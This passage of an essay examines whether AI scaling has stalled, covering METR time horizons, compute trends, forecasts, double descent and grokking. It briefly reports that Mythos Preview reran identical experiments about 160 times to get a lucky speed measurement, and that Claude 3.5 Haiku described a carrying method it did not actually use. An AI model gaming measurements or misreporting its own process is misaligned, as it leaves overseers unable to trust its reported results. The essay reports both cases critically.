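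A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase per year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum analysis from early 2026, found the same rate, up from about threefold per year before 2024, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. The November figures show no slowing yet.

The falling loss alone can't explain such a fast pace. If mistakes per step had declined only in line with the reducible loss, a tenfold gain would have required at least 400,000 times the compute every year. No developer has come near that, even counting better algorithms. The mistakes that spoil a task must have become rarer much faster than prediction errors in general. This is plausible because much of the loss comes from wording that doesn't affect the result, and because later training rewards finished tasks instead of likely text.

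### Random slips or missing abilities

METR's data can also be used to test whether models fail through random slips, as the formula assumes. If they did, and the number of steps in a task grew in proportion to the time a human needs for it, a model's 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon, since ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 is 0.32. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* finds that the 80 per cent horizon is four to ten times shorter than the 50 per cent horizon. For the best public models in early 2026, METR estimated a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of an hour and a half.

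A model's repeated attempts at the same task tend to give the same result. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If each of the six attempts had been an independent coin toss, about 3 per cent of tasks would have given the same result every time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) looked at 26 models on all 228 tasks and found that repeated attempts agreed in 83 per cent of cases, compared with the roughly 60 per cent expected if attempts were independent.

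Some tasks probably contain a step that the model can't do at all. It needs a new ability for that step, and becoming more reliable at the others won't help. Tasks that are equally long for people may also take a model very different numbers of steps, but the number would have to vary about twentyfold to lower the success rate from 90% to 10%. Either way, pᵗ describes adding up numbers better than it describes writing software. The formula explains how small improvements can matter a great deal, but it is not a forecast.

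### How accurate the horizons are

The longest horizons are very uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. The 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable on that collection. In June, it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and reported that it could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do (METR, 2026). METR also reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and rejected at least 16 per cent of those that the scoring program had passed, according to Metavert.

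The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for failed human attempts and uncertain timings. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. An untested bias could still change the doubling time. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger contractors, the long tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than METR's figures.

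Nguyen and Fithian also question whether equal ratios on the chart are equal gains. They estimated how hard each task is for the models and compared this with the time people take. Difficulty rises with time over most of the range but hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are factors of ten. They do not dispute the exponential growth, and their own estimates of ability, suitably rescaled, nearly match METR's chart. But difficulty may not keep rising in the same way for tasks that take people a week or a month.

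### Benchmarks that fill up or leak

Ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, can make progress look slower than it is. Krakauer fitted curves to the best scores over time. On two well-known tests of knowledge, MMLU and GPQA Diamond, the curves level off at 94 and 92 per cent. A score that can't exceed 100 has to flatten even if the models keep improving, and once all the leading models score close to the top, the test is no longer useful for comparing them.

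Leakage has the opposite effect. Training text comes largely from the web, where many test questions appear with their answers, so a model may recall an answer it could not have worked out. Krakauer adds that developers know the benchmarks and optimise for them. This is a good reason to discount a high score on an old public test. It applies less to METR's horizons, because METR keeps many of its tasks private, and not at all to the running totals, because a program can generate new ones.

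The research group Epoch AI tries to avoid saturation by combining many benchmarks into one index, so that harder tests still measure progress once models score near the maximum on easier ones. In December 2025 it reported that the best score on this index had risen almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that. Unlike a time horizon, a point on the index doesn't correspond to anything outside the tests.

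Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that this weakness affects every measure of AI progress. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but no unit of AI ability has that property. One more point on a benchmark might reflect a small improvement or a huge one, so claims such as "progress is exponential" or "returns are diminishing" are incomplete unless they specify what is being measured. Critics overlook this when they take a flattening loss to mean that intelligence is flattening, and so do enthusiasts when they take a doubled time horizon to mean doubled intelligence.

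### Performance at real work

Benchmark tasks are tidier than most jobs. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they require no background knowledge of the project. METR finds that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside AI companies. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI's models achieved on its own staff's research tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures put OpenAI's internal horizon at about 12 minutes. METR did not measure the extrapolated horizons, and some of the tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. He also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at the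 same reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolated. Real work is therefore much harder for the models than the benchmarks suggest, and their progress at it may be slower too.

A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee work of a professional standard. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of employees.

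The gap is widest where success is hard to check. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR nevertheless rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below" a year earlier. A change over one year is weak evidence of a trend, and METR expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

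### When diminishing returns carry over

Diminishing returns in loss carry over most directly to tasks made up of short, separate predictions, where a mistake in one doesn't affect the others and so gains don't compound. If a phone keyboard's suggestions go from 98 to 99 per cent correct, the user makes one fewer correction per hundred words. Halving the errors again saves only half a correction per hundred words.

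Diminishing returns in prediction carry over much less to long tasks that fail on a single error, especially if a model can check its work along the way. Raising accuracy on each step from 98 to 99 per cent doubles the length of task that a model can finish, and at some point people can hand over a whole job instead of part of one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that value may follow length, since people are generally paid for their time. That holds only if somebody can verify a week's work in much less than a week.

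When people work with a model, the gain depends on how much of the work it speeds up. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, which came out four months later, and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours. This was a pilot with a single task whose result is easy to measure, but the newer model saved skilled people nearly half their working time.

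A lower loss may bring almost no benefit when the model lacks something that more accurate prediction doesn't supply, such as judgement about which experiment is worth doing. The tasks that GPT-5 failed at every attempt may be of this kind. If so, returns would diminish early, no matter how many familiar steps the model could complete in a row.

The loss curve therefore can't establish that progress is stalling. Among software tasks with checkable results, the length of task that models could handle was still growing tenfold a year in November 2026. A critic could still argue that the compute used was growing faster than the benefit, but whether that's true depends on how much compute developers used to achieve these gains and what they used it for.

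## What has been scaled since 2024

Developers' spending on computing power has grown quickly, but the length of the software tasks their models can complete has grown faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of findings, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while METR's time horizons, which measure this task length, were growing about tenfold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The comparison is rough, because some of this money pays for running models for customers and a dollar buys more computation every year.

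In late 2024, developers also shifted compute from larger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. In 2026, they returned to larger pretraining runs as well.

### The disappointing runs of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off, and that AI was "back in the age of wonder and discovery". He was by then running a startup with much less money than its rivals, so this view suited his interests. But OpenAI employees gave a similar account to The Information, a technology news site. They said the company's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might be no better than existing models at programming.

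OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. Lockwood calculates in *GPT 4.5* that these were 15 and 10 times the prices for GPT-4o. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

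GPT-4.5's larger pretraining run still improved the model about as much as earlier runs implied. tmychow checked this in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* using eight Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Their scores form a rough curve of performance against pretraining compute, and because Meta released them all within eight months of 2024, better training methods can't explain much of the difference between them. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4 and scored on the curve or slightly above it, though competitors were getting more for their money in other ways.

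Each earlier GPT generation used about 100 times the compute of the one before. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations to continue that pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, and explains why with illustrative costs. Until late 2024, pretraining typically took 100 times as much compute as all later training, say $200 million against $2 million. New methods of training models to reason then gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, reducing the total cost in this example from $202 million to $22 million. Applying these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and more experiments than OpenAI could manage with competitors so close.

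SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of progress at OpenAI did not come from larger pretraining runs. Other developers followed a similar course. Epoch AI estimates that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute.

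### Larger models return

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that pretraining was "continuing to give us gains" (Patel, in *Dario Amodei*, an interview). Two months later the company announced Claude Mythos Preview. In the model's system card, a report on tests before release, Anthropic combined scores on hundreds of benchmarks into one index. The index had been rising steadily, but with Mythos Preview it rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast, depending on which earlier model marks the start of the change. Anthropic warns that the model's score is uncertain because few benchmarks are hard enough for it. A reader commenting on *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the jump, quotes later figures from Anthropic that put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend line rising 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead of the trend.

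Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 but hasn't published its size. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates from the available hardware that the largest models of 2026 have about 10 trillion parameters and took 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations to pretrain. This is close to what GPT-5 would have needed to stay on the old trend. Nesov thinks Mythos 5 is probably one of these models.

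Nesov's method may also explain why developers waited. Chips must read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token, so a model too large for a group of closely linked chips answers slowly. By his calculation, the servers of 2023 and 2024 could run models of at most about 1.1 to 1.3 trillion parameters at a practical speed. The racks that arrived in 2025 raised the limit to about 27 trillion. Prices are consistent with this explanation. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens for Mythos 5, while OpenAI charged $75 for GPT-4.5.

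OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after pretraining it on more than 100,000 chips in Texas. The Chinese news report *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026) says that Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, called it the company's largest training project so far. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but doesn't say how much each contributed.

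| Model | Released | Training compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | About 10 times GPT-4's | Outside estimate, matching OpenAI's stated aim |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Outside estimate |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Probably less than GPT-4.5's | Outside estimate |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | About 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations | Outside estimate from hardware |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI's largest project, no figure | Company statement |

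Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used over 10²⁶ operations in training. If the figure for Mythos 5 is right, the largest training runs grew by a factor of up to 13 in the following 16 months.

### What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning cost

Longer reasoning can be an inexpensive way to improve a model's performance. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in a 2024 talk that letting a poker program compute for 20 seconds had helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. But the extra computation adds to the cost each time the model is used.

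In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much reinforcement learning and inference compute each improve a model's scores. He started from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing its scores on a mathematics contest called AIME as each kind of compute increases. Both scores rise in nearly straight lines on a logarithmic scale. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raises the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raises it from about 33 to 66. The second line is half as steep, so going from 20 to 80 per cent through reinforcement learning would take four tenfold increases in compute instead of two, or 10,000 times as much. A later graph for o3 is consistent with this, with a 10,000-fold increase raising the score from about 26 to 88 per cent.

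To include pretraining in the comparison, Ord used two outside estimates that increasing training compute 100 times, or one GPT generation, gives about the same improvement as increasing inference compute 1,000 times. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, so it would take about a millionfold increase to get the same gain. This inefficiency doesn't surprise him, because he estimates that reinforcement learning gains less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

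Scaling up reinforcement learning was still worthwhile because it started with so little compute. If reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.10 times that of pretraining. Once the two are equal, as a chart from xAI suggested they were for Grok 4 in July 2025, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times. Ord estimates that the first millionfold increase in reinforcement learning at most doubled total training compute. Another millionfold increase would multiply it by about a million. xAI would have to replace each of the 200,000 chips used to train Grok 4 with five data centres of 200,000 chips.

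Unlike training costs, inference costs recur with every answer, so selling more answers doesn't spread them. Developers already spent more on running their models than on training them. The first reasoning models cost only about 1 per cent more to train than the models they were built on, but their best results needed around 30 times as much reasoning. Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, followed by "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". After that, he thought, developers could give a model more time to think but might no longer be able to use more compute to make it more intelligent.

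### Answers to Ord

Epoch AI's figures for the same period are much more favourable to later training. It found that tripling the compute for later training was at least as useful as tripling it for pretraining. Ord's ratios imply that later training would need 27 times the compute to match a tripling of pretraining, because a million is the cube of a hundred. Some of the difference may arise because Epoch AI compares finished reasoning models, which also use more compute to answer, whereas Ord counts that extra compute separately.

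Amodei told Patel that Anthropic sees the same straight lines on a wide variety of tasks, not only mathematics contests. This supports Ord's claim about the shape of the curve, which is that each equal gain requires multiplying the compute. It doesn't show how steep the lines are, and Patel pointed out that nobody has published a scaling law for reinforcement learning. Ord's lines also describe OpenAI's methods up to 2025, and a developer would look for a more efficient method before paying a bill a million times larger.

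A preprint of the same analysis, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, predicts that most future gains from this approach will require orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens. GPT-6 Astra's results are some evidence against that. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes. Astra also reportedly completes many tasks with less written reasoning. Less time doesn't necessarily mean less compute, since a larger model uses more compute per token, but the gain clearly didn't come from longer reasoning alone.

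The supply of inference is growing too. According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, it would grow about a hundredfold in three years, though more users will be sharing it. Ord associates an increase of that size with a benchmark score rising from 20 to 80 per cent.

Ord's arithmetic has held up better than his conclusion, which assumed that pretraining had stalled and left inference as the only affordable kind of scaling. Within a year, developers were training much larger models again.

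### Size, methods, data and tools

Nobody outside the companies can say precisely how much each cause has contributed to recent progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 essay, guesses that better algorithms account for 60 to 80 per cent of it, and that more training compute and more spending on data account for the rest. Better methods can save a lot of compute. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment, compares published families of models, each trained in one way at several sizes. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, the newer methods reached the same score with less than a tenth of the compute, without training on any text written by other models.

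It is hard to tell whether Mythos Preview improved because of its size or because of other research advances. Leaked information described it as part of a new tier of models larger than Anthropic's Opus line. It jumped ahead of the old trend, while Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, stayed on it. If the leak is accurate, this suggests that size made the difference. But Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to particular advances by its human researchers, and withholds the details. Both explanations could be true if the advances were in how to train very large models.

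Some methods also help only when the model is large. In a sparse model, each token uses only a fraction of the parameters. Nesov cites measurements in which using one parameter in eight was as beneficial as tripling the compute, and using one in thirty was as beneficial as multiplying it by six. This is an improvement in design, but it requires a model with many more parameters in total.

Finding better methods also takes compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* includes an estimate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. So even if better algorithms cause most of the progress, developers may find them partly because they have more compute.

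In one Anthropic test, better software around a model improved results about as much as a new model did. Models in the test rewrite a piece of code to run faster. Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times as fast with the standard software and 427 times as fast with experimental software. Mythos Preview, the new model, made it 399 times as fast with the standard software.

### Two meanings of "scaling"

In April 2025, Marcus wrote that "Scaling has run out" (*Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason*, 2025). His main evidence was Meta's Llama 4. He quoted Andrei Burkov's observation that 2 trillion parameters and 30 trillion tokens had not made the model better than smaller models trained to reason. This was a fair criticism of relying on size. But the smaller models did better partly because they used more compute after pretraining, which many people would also call scaling.

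If scaling means only larger pretraining runs, it largely paused between GPT-4 and late 2025. The few much larger models from that period were better, but not by enough to justify their price. Larger runs resumed in 2026, along with some of the biggest gains on record. The estimates behind this account are uncertain, and other things improved at the same time, so this doesn't prove that size caused the gains. But it is strong evidence against the idea that larger runs had permanently stopped being useful.

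Scaling never paused if it means more compute of any kind. Even the term "training compute" is open to interpretation. Epoch AI asks, for example, whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a large model that wrote training text for it.

Critics can reasonably object that the broad definition makes scaling impossible to refute, since almost every new method uses compute. Amodei would answer that he has held the broad view since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In it he listed seven things that matter, including raw compute, the amount and quality of the data, and a training goal that can keep driving improvement. He also claimed that clever new techniques matter very little. That claim could be wrong, and it fits poorly with the guess that algorithms account for most of the progress. A new design that matched the best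 models with a thousandth of the compute would refute it.

No kind of compute can keep growing at the present rate indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that the leading companies' compute has grown faster than the world's total supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Once they have most of the supply, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry builds more, and the industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

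### Are reasoning and tools just patches?

Krishnan's complaint that developers add epicycles instead of changing the core applies most naturally to reasoning and tools. Whether an addition is a patch depends partly on whether it helps in cases it wasn't designed for. Ptolemy's equant improved the theory of several planets, while a small circle added to correct one error in the predicted motion of Mars would have helped only with Mars. It also depends on whether the addition improves with more compute alone or needs new human work for every case.

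Longer reasoning looks like a general method. Ord found similar gains from it on mathematics contests and on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. It also didn't require anyone to write a procedure for each problem.

The training that produces the reasoning is harder to judge. Patel objected to Amodei that companies now build practice environments to teach models particular programs, such as Excel or Slack. He suggested that a system that could really learn would pick these up on the job, as people do. Amodei replied that GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of web pages and could do things nobody had trained it to do, such as continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, though not very well. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as its tasks become more varied,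 and says it already carries over to work that a computer can't check. METR's results are less encouraging, since it found the weakest performance on that kind of work.

Tools can be either patches or general skills. A connector that a programmer writes for one application is a patch, because the next application needs another. Franzen (2026), in *Welcome to the AGI era*, reports that OpenAI designed Astra to do without such connectors by working with browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs through the screen, much as a person does. This replaces many special-purpose tools with one skill, which is the opposite of adding epicycles.

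Some faults persist despite case-by-case repairs. While trying to speed up a program, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. Anthropic had assigned several full-time employees to faults of this general kind for months, and didn't expect better instructions or feedback to fix them. Such faults support the critics' argument better than reasoning or tools do, because adding corrections has not removed the underlying problem.

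### How the forecasts turned out

Forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics most of all. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares these and other forecasts with events. Todd himself had given a 7 per cent chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted the progress in mathematics in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

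Todd expected faster progress than most people, but he still forecast that models would score only 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, it was $100 billion by July.

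These results are strong evidence against an imminent stall. In a March 2025 article, Todd predicted that pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference compute and the software around models would all keep helping, and he reports that so far they have. Because they all improved together, we can't tell from the scores how far larger models alone would have got. Todd, like most forecasters, also correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

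Todd judges that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, is harsher. It lists two forecasts as missed, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that AI would write 90 per cent of code. But it collects the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the least careful, and it had reached a verdict on only five. Amodei told Patel that the 90 per cent figure came true at Anthropic and at many of its customers, which are a much smaller group than the whole software industry.

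Marcus's record is mixed. He published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. In March 2024 he predicted that reaching the level of GPT-5 would be hard and that many companies would end up with similar models. He was right that it would be hard. Many people had expected GPT-5 in late 2023, but OpenAI didn't release it until August 2025, after GPT-4.5 had probably proved too weak to be called GPT-5. He did much worse when he treated the difficulty as permanent. In an April 2025 essay, he cited a study in which models failed at Olympiad mathematics. About three months later, a Google DeepMind system scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score.

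Epoch AI forecast in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and this appears to have been correct. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) records Sutskever's still unresolved prediction that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what models can do. On Nesov's projections, no developer will use 100 times the pretraining compute of Mythos 5 until sometime between 2028 and 2031.

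## Whether more parameters means more curve fitting

The largest models of 2026 may have about 10 trillion parameters, and critics often treat that size alone as evidence that the models only fit curves. Physicists have a saying about this. In 1953 Freeman Dyson showed Enrico Fermi a calculation that matched Fermi's measurements well but relied on four adjustable parameters. Fermi was unimpressed and replied that his friend John von Neumann could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with a fifth.

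In 2010 Jürgen Mayer, Khaled Khairy and Jonathon Howard did this in *Drawing an Elephant with Four Complex Parameters*. They drew it as a Fourier series, so von Neumann's joke and the complaint about epicycles rest on the same mathematics.

### Why extra parameters looked dangerous

Suppose ten equally spaced measurements lie along a straight line, each with a small random error. A fitted line has two parameters and misses most of the points slightly. A polynomial with ten parameters can pass through all of them. But at the next point, the line's prediction is typically wrong by about 0.7 times the measurement error, and the polynomial's by about 430 times. The polynomial's extra parameters have fit the errors, which statisticians call overfitting. Textbooks therefore advised keeping the number of parameters well below the number of measurements.

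Neural networks often break this rule and still perform well on new data. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on photographs with randomly assigned labels. The networks learned the labels perfectly, which they could only do by memorising them. When trained on correct labels, the same networks classified most new photographs correctly.

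A network that could memorise all its training data doesn't necessarily do so. Similarly, a large network, like a sum of circles, can approximate almost any function, but the function it learns depends on the data and on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others.

### Double descent

In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern they called double descent. As a model gains parameters, its error on new data first falls, then rises to a peak when it has about as many parameters as training examples, and then falls again.

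The simplest case is a formula that adds up p random features, each multiplied by a parameter, fitted to 100 noisy examples. Once p exceeds 100, infinitely many parameter settings fit the examples exactly. Ordinary training that starts from zero picks the setting with the smallest sum of squared parameters. If the features are independent and follow a bell curve, noise in the examples increases the squared error on new data. The increase is the variance of the noise multiplied by p/(99 − p) when p is below 99, and by 100/(p − 101) when p is above 101.

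| Parameters | Error from noise, as a multiple of its variance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

Noise does as little harm with 1,000 parameters as with 10. Near 100 parameters, few parameter settings fit every point, and those that do rely on large positive and negative values that nearly cancel. With 1,000, training can spread each error over many parameters, so that it barely affects new predictions.

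Keeping the parameters small also loses part of the true pattern. If the pattern depends equally on all 1,000 features, the fit captures only about a tenth of it. Extra parameters therefore help only if the true pattern is the kind that training tends to find.

Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that none of this is unique to neural networks. A polynomial with far too many terms also predicts well if the fitting procedure penalises the higher powers more heavily. In general, he recommends allowing very complicated functions but preferring simple ones. The quadrillion-parameter proposal from Q Labs is consistent with this approach, since it works only with strong weight decay, which keeps parameters small.

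### The preference for simple functions

Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues measured this preference in 2018 with networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no answer. There are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions of this kind, and nearly all are patternless. The researchers set the parameters at random, without any training, and the networks computed simple functions vastly more often than complicated ones. Most parameter settings evidently produce one of a small number of simple functions.

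*Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor* (Mingard and colleagues, 2025) explains why the strength of the preference matters. The number of possible functions grows exponentially with complexity, so the many complex functions would overwhelm a mild preference for simplicity. In these networks, the probability of any one function falls exponentially as its complexity increases, which roughly cancels the growth in number. Networks altered to weaken the preference generalised worse on structured data.

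Most of this evidence comes from networks and tasks small enough to analyse exactly. Nobody can yet specify which functions are simple for a large language model, and they may not be the ones a physicist would choose. The theory also leaves some oddities unexplained. Gwern (2024) lists several in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, including that networks need more data than people do and that small, deliberate changes to an input easily fool them. He guesses, though he rates the idea "unlikely", that the brain generalises better because it is vastly more overparameterised, which would mean that today's models have too few parameters for the data they are trained on.

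### A network that learned to add

Researchers have almost completely reverse-engineered one overparameterised network. Its task was to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 from any total of 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible sums. The model had roughly 227,000 parameters, nearly 60 for every training example. Its inputs were arbitrary tokens, with nothing to mark them as numbers.

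At first the network memorised the training sums. It soon got all of them right but nearly all the others wrong, and this didn't change for thousands of passes over the examples. After about ten thousand passes, its answers to the unseen sums improved rapidly until almost all were correct. This delayed improvement is called grokking. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, recount that a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

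Nanda's team then worked out the method. The network gives each number a an angle wa on a circle, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It stores the angle as a sine and a cosine, and combines the two numbers using the formulas

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

For each possible answer c, it then computes

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc

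This equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for every other c. The wrapping needs no separate step, because 113 steps make a whole number of turns.

With a single value of k, the margin is tiny because some wrong answer always scores 0.998. The network used five values, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added the results. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6. Removing any of the five frequencies made the network's predictions worse, while removing other frequencies did no harm.

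The network's method is built from circles, like Ptolemy's, but it is exact. Circles can approximate a planet's path whatever causes that path, whereas adding on a clock is turning through one angle and then another. Whether a model built from circles has the mechanism therefore depends on what the circles describe.

The network changed gradually, although its improvement on unseen sums was sudden. The circle method was already developing while the test answers were still wrong, but the memorised answers outweighed it. Vikrant Varma and colleagues explained the switch in *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency* (2023). Memorising needs larger parameters for every extra example, whereas the circle method needs parameters of the same size however many sums there are. With enough examples, weight decay therefore favours the circle method. They predicted that a network that had learned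 the rule would return to memorising if they continued training it on few enough examples, and it did.

Counting parameters can't distinguish the network that memorised from the network that found the rule, because they are the same network at different times. This is also a clear counterexample to premise 3, that more parameters and more data never turn fit into mechanism, because here more data made the difference between memorising and finding the rule.

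This is a favourable example, though, because the data had no noise, a short exact rule existed, and training repeated the same examples thousands of times. Language models see most of their text only once or a few times. Training also does not always find the same rule. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong and colleagues, 2023) found that modest changes to the network's design led it to learn a different method for the same task.

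### Partial rules in language models

Language models also learn to add, but their methods are less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues looked inside several models and found that they solved short arithmetic problems using many separate neurons rather than a single procedure. Each neuron responded to a simple condition, such as the answer lying between 150 and 180 or one of the numbers being even, and raised the probability of answers that fit that condition. No neuron could solve a problem alone, but together they usually produced the right answer.

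In 2025 Anthropic published a similar finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku in the Transformer Circuits Thread, its online series of interpretability papers. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the total at around 92 and another to work out that the last digit was 5, from the 6 and the 9. Combining the two results gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

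These rules are more than a table of memorised sums. If the estimate is never off by more than four, only one number in range can end in the right digit, so the estimate and the last digit together give the exact sum. The small network similarly combines five frequencies, each of which is ambiguous by itself. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark report in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that three mid-sized language models place numbers on a helix, whose circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and rotate along it to add.

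But the estimate has to be accurate enough, and nothing guarantees that it will be for numbers much longer than those in the training text, whereas the school method works for any length. A critic can fairly say that addition has a compact mechanism, yet some models learned a patchwork even after seeing many examples. One plausible reason is that exact long sums are rare in ordinary text, so learning to do them hardly lowers the loss.

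### How much of a large model researchers can explain

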